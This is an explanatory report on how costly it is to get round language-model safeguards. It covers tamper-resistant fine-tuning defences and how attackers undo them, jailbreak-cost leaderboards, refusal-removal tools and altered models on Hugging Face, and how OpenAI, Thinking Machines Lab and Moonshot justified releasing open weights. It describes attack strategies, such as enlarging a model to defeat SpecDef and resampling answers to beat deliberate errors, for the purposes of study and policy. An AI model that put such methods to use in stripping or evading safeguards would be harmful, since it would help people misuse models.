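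| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, with suppression after training | Filtering, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The amount needed to undo the safeguard rose more than fivefold only for suppression during training. Filtering alone became slightly easier to undo, and suppression after training changed in much the same way.

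These figures help estimate the exponent k, which describes how fast the cost of removing a safeguard grows with a model's size. Each token takes about nine times as much computing in the largest model as in the smallest, so the computing needed to undo suppression applied during training rose about 49-fold, which makes k about 1.8. The same calculation gives about 0.9 for filtering alone. That is less than the 1.1 a filtered model of 700 billion parameters would need to withstand an attacker with $10,000 for three years, even if attacks got cheaper only as fast as hardware does.

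Both exponents are rough estimates even within the range of the experiment, because the researchers used weaker suppression at the largest model size and trained each model only once. The results for medicine may also not hold for virology or hacking.

Breaking the safeguard also took very little text compared with training the model. The attacker needed about 0.017% as much text as the developer had used for the smallest model, and 0.010% for the largest. The largest model took more text to break, but a smaller share of what its developer had used. If the 0.010% figure held for a model that cost $10 million to train, undoing the suppression would take about $1,000 of computing.

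Every defence in the experiment failed within the amount of fine-tuning the researchers tried. Suppression during training slowed the attack more than a finer filter that removed individual medical words and phrases, but on tests of medical questions this advantage had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that they were supposed to keep.

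One variant of the method gives another reason not to judge a safeguard by the model's behaviour at release. It looked stronger because it raised the model's prediction error on medical papers by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for the standard variant at the same size. But the two took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to undo, and the variant that looked stronger did far more damage to the model's performance in biology.

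### A limit on slowing the attacker

Many defences aim to make harmful fine-tuning slow. Rosati and colleagues asked how much any such defence could slow it. Training is a little like walking downhill towards fewer errors. Where the ground curves sharply, a long step overshoots the bottom, so the trainer has to take shorter steps and more of them. In the formula Rosati and colleagues use, the number of steps that the best standard training methods need grows at least with the square root of the curvature. Making the curvature 10,000 times as great would require about 100 times as many steps.

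A developer can create this curvature without changing any of the model's answers. The researchers' method, SpecDef, enlarges certain weights in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect. The change takes less than 15 seconds on OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model. When the researchers enlarged the weights by a factor of 10,000, every attempt they made to fine-tune that model for harm wrecked its general language ability. They count this as a success for the defence because the attacker is left with a useless model. Three more sophisticated training methods also failed against SpecDef on a smaller model once the factor was large enough.

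But they also proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model bigger. If M is the largest enlargement in the weights, a model with about k times as many layers can reduce it to:

M^(1/k)

Here k is a number of layers, not the exponent from the last section. If M is 1 million, doubling the layers reduces it to 1,000, and tripling them reduces it to 100. The developer has to raise M enormously to force the attacker to add even a few more layers.

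The test used a small model with 360 million parameters. When the developer enlarged the weights by a factor of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times as large as the protected one. The attacker's model had to be about six times as large at a factor of 1 million, and about ten times as large at 10 million. At a factor of 10 million, each training step took the attacker 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which is less than three times as long. Longer encryption keys, by contrast, favour the defender.

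The proof covers defences that work by slowing training in common kinds of network, including SpecDef itself. It doesn't help an attacker find documents that the developer left out of the training data. Rosati and colleagues still think such defences are useful where nobody is attacking, for example to stop companies from removing safeguards by accident. They expect them to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state.

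Another drawback of SpecDef for a developer who publishes weights is that it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only certain kinds of training.

### Making the answers unreliable

A developer can also accept that someone will remove a model's refusals, and instead try to make the altered model less useful. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained models to behave normally as released but to give wrong answers once an attacker had altered the model. The answers look complete and confident but contain at least one serious mistake. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has to check them all.

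Russinovich tested eight models on requests about chemical and biological weapons. He removed the refusals from protected and unprotected versions of each, then had another AI model look for mistakes that would make a procedure fail. The defence met his targets on seven of the eight models, where between 51% and 90% of the protected versions' answers had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. A standard automatic grader that scores how helpful an answer seems usually rated the protected and unprotected versions about equally.

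How much the defence raises an attacker's costs depends on how expensive it is to act on a bad answer. Suppose each attempt costs $10,000 and a fatal flaw wastes the money. For Qwen3-14B, the defence raised the share of flawed answers from 19% to 90%, so the average cost of finding an answer without a fatal flaw would rise from about $12,000 to $99,000. For Qwen3.5-27B, the share rose from 13% to 51%, so the cost would rise only from about $11,500 to $20,000. The real costs could be higher, since an answer in which the grader found no fatal flaw may still be wrong.

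Attackers can easily ask a model again instead of acting on its first answer, though. Russinovich sampled 64 answers to each of 24 requests and combined the answers to each one. He recovered a fully usable procedure for two of the requests on the protected Qwen3-14B, compared with 18 on the unprotected version, and for 15 on the protected Qwen3.5-27B. About half of the protected Qwen3.5-27B's answers were flawed, but the correct details recurred often enough to stand out.

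The wrong details often recurred on Qwen3-14B too. In a larger test with 74 requests, an attacker using a rule for when to trust the combined answer would have trusted it for 15 requests, and 10 of those answers contained a serious error. The share of requests with a fully correct result rose from 4% with no checking to 16% when the attacker could check half of the details, and to 42% when they could check all of them.

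Outside information weakens the defence further. After Russinovich fine-tuned the altered Qwen3-14B on unchecked answers from a different model, the share of its answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%. An attacker with access to a good enough second model might not need the altered one, though. The defence does not stop jailbreaks, and it fails completely if an ordinary version of the same model is public, so a developer can use it only for a new model.

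Deliberate errors also carry risks. A mistake in a chemical procedure can make it more dangerous, and Russinovich found signs of this in 6.9% of the protected models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from unprotected ones. People who download an altered model to avoid needless refusals could receive false answers without knowing why. On some models, the errors also spread to harmless questions about laboratory work. Russinovich considers constructing safe errors reliably to be an unsolved problem that stands in the way of deployment.

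### What a step count can show

The amount of effort in a training step varies between experiments. Each step covered about 30,000 tokens of scientific text in *Deep Ignorance*, but four multiple-choice questions in the October test of the same models. Before comparing two results, a developer has to convert the step counts into processor-hours and allow for failed runs.

Even after that conversion, the figure is an upper limit on the cost of breaking the safeguard only if the attack succeeded. When a model resists 10,000 steps, the researchers learn only that this attack, with these settings, needs more than 10,000 steps, and a different attack might need 100.

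O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about knowledge instead of cost. A determined attacker could recover at least as much dangerous knowledge as testers do, and might recover more with a better method.

To establish the minimum effort needed to undo a safeguard, someone would have to prove that no attack takes less, however the attacker rewrites the weights and whatever training method they use. Rosati and colleagues found no earlier defence with a theoretical guarantee, and their own guarantee holds only against people who aren't trying to get round the defence.

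A developer worried about an attacker with $10,000 can reject a safeguard as soon as one tester breaks it for less. If every tester fails, the developer has some reason to trust the safeguard, especially if the testers were skilled, had large budgets and tried very different methods. But the developer still doesn't know that the attacker will need more than $10,000.

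## What has been measured on models in use

Most of the experiments in the last section used small models that researchers had prepared themselves. Other researchers have measured the cost of getting past the safeguards of models that people use, and some have collected data on what happens to open-weight models after release. The most detailed cost figures are for closed models. A developer deciding whether to publish weights still needs these figures, because an attacker could use a closed model with weak safeguards instead.

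### From jailbreak tests to dollars

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ranked four hosted models by the cost of jailbreaking them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team started with 67 known techniques, which combine in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations on harmful requests in five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it got specific, relevant answers to at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

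The simplest way to price a universal jailbreak is to divide what the testers spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten minor variations on one idea are harder to stumble on than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend before finding the first one:

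Expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor

A candidate is one combination of techniques. The price per attempt is what the company charges to process the prompt and the answer. The duplication factor is 1 when the successful candidates are all different, and it rises as they become more alike.

When no candidate works, this formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule of thumb to report a lower bound instead. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, so an attacker picking at random would have to test more than 330 on average. They estimate that this search would cost at least $14,200.

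This bound depends on how long the testers kept looking. If they had stopped after 100 failures, the bound for the same model would have been about $1,400. It also covers only the kind of search they ran, which left out attacks that adjust to the model's answers. Those attacks cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards. Someone with a better method might break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,200.

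### How the price depends on the attacker

The main estimates assume a thrifty attacker, who tries each candidate on eight requests and gives a full test of about 100 attempts only to those that succeed on at least half. Timm and colleagues also priced a blind attacker, who gives every candidate the full test. If one candidate in 20 passes the first check, the thrifty attacker makes an average of about 13 attempts per candidate, compared with 103 for the blind attacker.

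| Subject | Grok 4.5, thrifty | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, thrifty | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

FAR.AI has published three prices for breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards in the cyber domain. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, the simple average, while the table gives $206 and $954. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption Timm and colleagues tried. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay, as FAR.AI points out.

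Skill makes a large difference too. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand, and 385 of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Someone searching at random would need to try about 16 combinations for each success on that model, and someone with the tester's experience would need one or two. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number would fall from about 56 to about two.

Biology was the only subject in which random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. For Grok 4.5, the expert did not find one either. According to the announcement, $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every subject, but Timm and colleagues counted any jailbreak that worked in at least one.

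A developer of an open-weight model could draw different conclusions about hacking and biology. In July, someone who wanted help with hacking could have used Grok 4.5 for about $200, so a safeguard that cost $10,000 to break would have added little protection to an equally capable open model. None of these four models offered help with biology as cheaply, so a safeguard there could have been worth more. But FAR.AI gave the companies its full results before publication, so these prices may not have lasted long.

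### Why a success rate hides the cost

Many tests report only how often attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one such test, in which the company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that models had to read. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so 2.3% of the time. A model that fails on the first attack scores the same on this measure as one that fails on the fifteenth.

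In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues tried to bring the work factor into these tests by counting the arithmetic operations an attack needs. They attacked ten small open-weight models in three ways, with up to ten attempts per request, and added up the computation used by the target model, the attacker's tools and the program that judged the answers. Their main figure is the average computation used per request by the time half of the requests have succeeded.

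All three attacks succeeded every time on an eight-billion-parameter model that had not yet had any refusal training. The success rate therefore doesn't show that the attack needing the most computing used more than six times as much as the one needing the least. The table shows a similar effect for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Of the two attacks in the table, one uses ready-made templates, and the other uses the model's weights to search automatically for effective wording.

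| Model size and attack | Success within ten attempts | Computing for half to succeed (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, automated search | 99% | 20.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, automated search | 73% | 399.7 |

When attacked with templates, the larger model looked almost as weak as the smaller one, although breaking it took nearly three times as much computing. The automated search took 20 times as much, but this should not reassure a developer much, because an attacker would choose the templates.

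The computing needed to break safeguards also changed during training, and sometimes fell. For Tulu 3, a model whose developers published several intermediate versions, the template attack needed 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage of instruction training and 25.7 trillion after the last. A developer that tests an early version may therefore overestimate the safeguards of the version it publishes. The computing needed also varied by subject. On one model with extra safety training, breaking the safeguards against harassment took about five times as much computing as breaking those against cybercrime.

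All these amounts come to very little money. A run of 200 requests took at most ten hours on one processor. Even at $3 an hour, the price of a more powerful H100, that is at most 15 cents a request. Ehghaghi and colleagues record an infinite cost for some attacks that never reached a 50% success rate, but this means only that ten attempts were not enough. The method is useful for ranking attacks and models, but it does not show that any of these models, the largest of which had eight billion parameters, would be expensive to break.

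Ehghaghi and colleagues used the smallest Qwen2.5 model to develop attacks, then tried them on a larger model from a later generation, which stood in for a closed model. The attacks worked 15% of the time within ten attempts. Published weights can therefore help attackers against other models, though in this case they didn't help much.

### Labour and the value of an answer

Neither measure includes labour. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which skilled people had to build, and they exclude wages for running it. They also don't account for the chance that the company closes the attacker's account partway through the search.

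*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports AISI's tests in working time instead. Getting a model to help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although AISI eventually broke the safeguards of every system it tested. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, seven hours would cost $700, more than three times FAR.AI's $206. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

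Both measures also leave out the value of the answers. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. They mention earlier research in which jailbreaks made a model's answers worse, and newer research in which this loss disappeared as models became more capable. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave the value of the output to future work and count every success equally, so an answer that anyone could find in a textbook counts as much as one that saves an attacker months. Both measures can help with the affordability test, but the profitability test also needs an estimate of what the attacker gains.

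Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The scale concentrates on cyberattacks and gives a jailbreak zero to three points each for capability gain, range of uses, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Capability gain matters most, and it scores zero if the jailbreak offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do. This criterion is close to a measure of marginal risk. The draft is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

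### Removal after release

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need to search for jailbreaks, because they can remove the refusals once and keep the altered model. In May 2026 the Financial Times tested how hard this was. A free tool removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware, according to the newspaper's account in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to answer. Llama 3.3 was well over a year old by then, but the tool's author said he had done the same to Google's new Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

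The author also told the newspaper that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per model. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in making the tool look popular.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, offers a partial check. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals, meaning models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 copies repackaged in formats that suit ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month before the tool appeared in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for a little over half of the originals published after it appeared, or roughly 800 by early March. The author's figure of 3,500 may be higher because it includes repackaged copies,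 and output may also have kept growing until May.

In 2024, Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one popular method, and by May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report. This count probably also includes copies. If each original had 2.4 copies, the average that 10a Labs found, the 6,000 models would include about 1,800 originals.

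Despite their differences, the counts are good evidence that people share breaks of refusal training. Most people who use an altered model evidently rely on one that someone else altered. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, but 61% of them had published only one, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a similar concentration in downloads, with the top 5% of providers accounting for more than 60% of them.

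The copies are also hard to withdraw. One of the three busiest accounts, which had published 936 copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models still circulate elsewhere. Jailbreaks of open-weight models can also last. In *Security Stress Test*, an assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI warns that people can reuse a single shared prompt indefinitely.

Users no longer need their own hardware to run altered models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that a company rents them out over the internet, including a version of GLM-5.3, whose release Z.ai had delayed to strengthen its controls. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers. It lets customers add their own filters but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

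The difficulty of installing altered models may have limited their use more than the difficulty of removing refusals did. 10a Labs also looked for programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. The growth began to speed up in mid-2025, before the removal tool existed, as altered models were becoming easier to install. If removing refusals had been the main obstacle, the growth should have sped up after the tool appeared. The timing is only suggestive, because the underlying models were also improving.

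### What the counts leave out

The totals depend heavily on what counts as an altered model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But 20 million of those downloads were of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that Mistral published itself. 10a Labs used a narrower definition, but it relied on an AI model to sort its search results and did not have people check the model's accuracy.

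The download count can also overstate the number of users, since one person may download several versions to compare them and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. The count doesn't measure what anyone did with the model. It is compatible with one in 10,000 of the 13 million downloads leading to a serious crime, which would mean 1,300 crimes, and with a rate of one in 10 million, which would probably mean one or two.

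Many users have lawful reasons. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. The tool's author objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may discuss. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or for writing malicious software. The other 75% could be used for good or bad purposes. These shares cover only programs that people publish openly, and criminals have good reason to keep working programs private. On the other hand, the programs had an average of only about seven "stars" from other GitHub users, so many of the malicious ones may hardly ever have been run.

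Direct evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an altered model to research an attack on a building, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the removal tool to someone planning scam calls. These cases show that people with bad intentions know about these models, but not how common such cases are or that the model gave these people anything they couldn't have got elsewhere.

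The counts also provide little evidence about pretraining data filtering, because 10a Labs counted only models from which people had removed refusals. They are less useful for judging the very large models whose release worries people most, since 41% of the models in the survey had between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits home computers. A list of altered models also contains only the successes. To judge how long a safeguard lasts, a developer would need to know how long after each release the first altered copy that worked well appeared, and which releases never had one.

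## How developers have justified releasing weights

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Moonshot have each publicly explained why they considered a model safe enough to publish. None of them relied on refusals to stop a determined attacker. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would stay below the company's danger threshold even if someone removed the safeguards. Thinking Machines Lab argued that its model Inkling added little to the risk from existing open models. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and argued that the model was still behind the best closed models.

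### gpt-oss: assuming the safeguards are gone

Before OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to try to make it as dangerous as they could. This is called worst-case fine-tuning: before release, a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. OpenAI's term is malicious fine-tuning.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues consider an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't afford to train an equally good model from scratch. The team acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training tools. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable, and then trained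 it further in biology and hacking.

OpenAI calls its threshold for serious concern High capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its closed models, below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

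The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on harder, professional-level puzzles rose by no more than chance could explain. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The original model had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals did not improve its results. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on hacking did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on someone else's live system.

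OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision to release the weights. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in either the biological and chemical domain or cybersecurity. An internal advisory group concluded that the model had not reached that level even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training tools. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

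This method makes the cost of circumvention almost irrelevant. A developer who relies on a safeguard has to estimate what it costs to break, how fast that cost will fall, and whether a hobbyist will post an altered copy. OpenAI assumed that an attacker had already broken the safeguards and measured what the altered model could do. If the altered model isn't dangerous, it doesn't matter whether altering it cost $200 or $2 million. It also makes sense to combine an expert attacker with a threshold defined in terms of novices, because an expert could do the training and give the result to people who couldn't.

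But "worst-case" overstates the result, because OpenAI's failure to make the model dangerous doesn't prove that nobody can. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that they had not put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They had some evidence that this last omission mattered little. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology documents for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well in biology. The filtering therefore seems to have given little protection, which also suggests that an attacker would gain little by reversing it.

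OpenAI's second question covered only biology. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they did not test whether it was ahead of other open models, though it may well have been. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later gave gpt-oss scores of 49.5 and 42.2 on two sets of hacking tasks. DeepSeek R1-0528, which OpenAI had used as a baseline in biology, scored 35.5 and 36.0. OpenAI could argue that a model can outperform weak competitors without being dangerous, and in August 2025 that was probably right.

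### How the comparison has aged

A year later, a developer could learn much less from finding that its model was weaker than the best closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network that an expert would need about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and four closed models had already completed all of them. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. K3 was far behind the best closed models on average, but it could already attack small, poorly defended networks by itself.

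Closed models have since advanced much further. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into a better-protected simulated network, with no planted way in, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and again nobody was defending the network. These simulations differ from the five that OpenAI used, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a model could now be well behind the best closed models and still be good at hacking.

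The decision to release gpt-oss looks more justified now than it did at the time, at least as far as hacking is concerned. Someone with better tools than OpenAI had in 2025 might get more out of gpt-oss, but they would do better to start from one of the stronger open models published since. A developer can't count on later models to reduce the risk in this way if its own model is dangerous on the day of its release.

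In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise OpenAI for measuring against a standard that keeps changing, relying on its own framework and having no external oversight. OpenAI did let SecureBio help with the testing, but it made the release decision alone. Petropoulos and colleagues also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. OpenAI's expensive tests therefore informed the decision on only one of several similar releases.

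### Inkling: no worse than what exists

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), released 16 days later, the company wrote that because neither Inkling nor a smaller version was among the most capable models, it had mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

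The developer's staff tested Inkling for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it, general misuse, and responses to harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open models. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI looked for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested for scheming and sabotage.

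The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to find the worst the model could do. The testing also included versions with refusals suppressed, according to NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling*, a page for developers who use the model. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Besides test scores, Thinking Machines Lab considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, might make harmful capabilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors their own comparison left out. This factor is particularly relevant to Inkling, which Willison describes as a base for customers to fine-tune with Tinker, the company's paid training service. Easy fine-tuning probably helps fraudsters as well as legitimate users such as hospitals.

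The conclusion is purely relative, though, so it would be equally true whether existing open models were harmless or already causing serious damage. Outsiders also have limited ways to check it. Willison found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers, and he found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data. That document would be little help to someone trying to learn which dangerous subjects Inkling's training data covered.

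The baseline was also about to change. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, twelve days after Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's. In the government tests, K3 scored 32% on a public measure of how far a model gets towards a working exploit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June. Thinking Machines Lab could have made its hacking test easier to pass by waiting two weeks, without changing its model.

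### Opening in stages

Thinking Machines Lab proposes staged release for models that might add risk. The developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights only if the evidence from earlier steps supports it. Early steps could include a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own machines, and access for vetted defenders. The company wants to choose the most open option the evidence allows at each point. A model it holds back could become safe to publish later, once defenders have had time to prepare.

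When customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines, the developer can watch how they alter it, see how much training it takes to change a behaviour, and switch off any version that goes wrong. An ordinary preview doesn't allow this. Thinking Machines Lab sells this kind of access, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

A preview with no observed misuse is weak evidence that releasing the weights will be safe, because an attacker who expects the weights in a month has good reason to wait and do the most harmful work in private. The developer would therefore need to run its own worst-case fine-tuning during the preview. The staged release also has to be quick, because a rival's release can end the head start it gives defenders.

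### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing some of the skill

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

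Moonshot compared the published Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained with the security material left in, a comparison developers rarely make in public. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

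The table adds other models' results from scores that Moonshot published and the Chinese news site IT之家 reproduced in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. ExploitBench is the public test on which K3 scored 32%. Only that figure comes from UK AISI and CAISI, who may have run the test differently.

| Model | Moonshot's own test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | 33.3% | 32% |
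| Kimi K3.1 Pro with security material | 90.5% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published (open) | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | – | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | – | 100% |

The removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and even that loss may be uncertain. Every score in the first column is a whole number of twenty-firsts (7, 19, 17, 18 and 12), so the test may have only 21 tasks. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. The increase from seven tasks to 17 between K3 and its successor is much too large to be due to chance.

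The removal does not make the safeguards any harder to circumvent for tasks that the published model can still solve. An attacker only has to get past any refusals, and K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting exploits for the government testers.

To recover the rest, an attacker could try to retrain the model on the removed material. The version that scored 90.5% shows that the model can reach that level with the right data, and OpenAI's team found hundreds of suitable puzzles in public competitions. Training on such puzzles didn't improve gpt-oss much, but that shouldn't reassure Moonshot, because gpt-oss was held back by a general weakness at long tasks that K3.1 Pro doesn't share to the same degree. Moonshot also can't rely on the better results for pretraining data filtering, because K3.1 Pro is built on K3, and the removal probably left in place whatever K3 had learned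 about security in its original training.

Computing would be the attacker's main expense. Renting 64 processors, enough to run K3, costs up to about $32,000 a week, and retraining such a model would probably take more of them. That would put off an amateur. But DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, scored halfway between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. An attacker who wanted slightly more skill than K3.1 Pro offers could use it to get half the difference without any training. In describing the announcement, Maier mentions no attempt by Moonshot to measure the cost of teaching the material back, which would show how much protection the removal provided.

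Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro's weights by comparing the model with others. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights followed in early November.

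This standard is looser than Thinking Machines Lab's because it counts closed models as part of what already exists, even though their developers can ban attackers and fix jailbreaks. Among the open models with an ExploitBench score in the table, K3.1 Pro leads by 20 points, so it would have failed Thinking Machines Lab's standard on that test. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's model scored higher, so K3.1 Pro would have passed.

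### Which arguments survive better models

OpenAI's main argument, that a model is too weak to be dangerous even without its safeguards, is the most reassuring one while it is true. It holds no matter how many altered copies people share or what rival developers do. But it will eventually fail if open models keep improving, because a fully altered one will cross the threshold for High capability. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might do so if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, such as making models harder to retrain for certain tasks.

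The argument that a model is no more dangerous than what already exists can keep working indefinitely, except for the developer in front. K3's developer could not have used it about hacking in July 2026, because K3 was better at hacking than every earlier open model the two institutes had tested. Once K3's weights were public, any developer with a model of similar skill could use the argument. Risk can therefore grow through many small steps, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem, and Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well.

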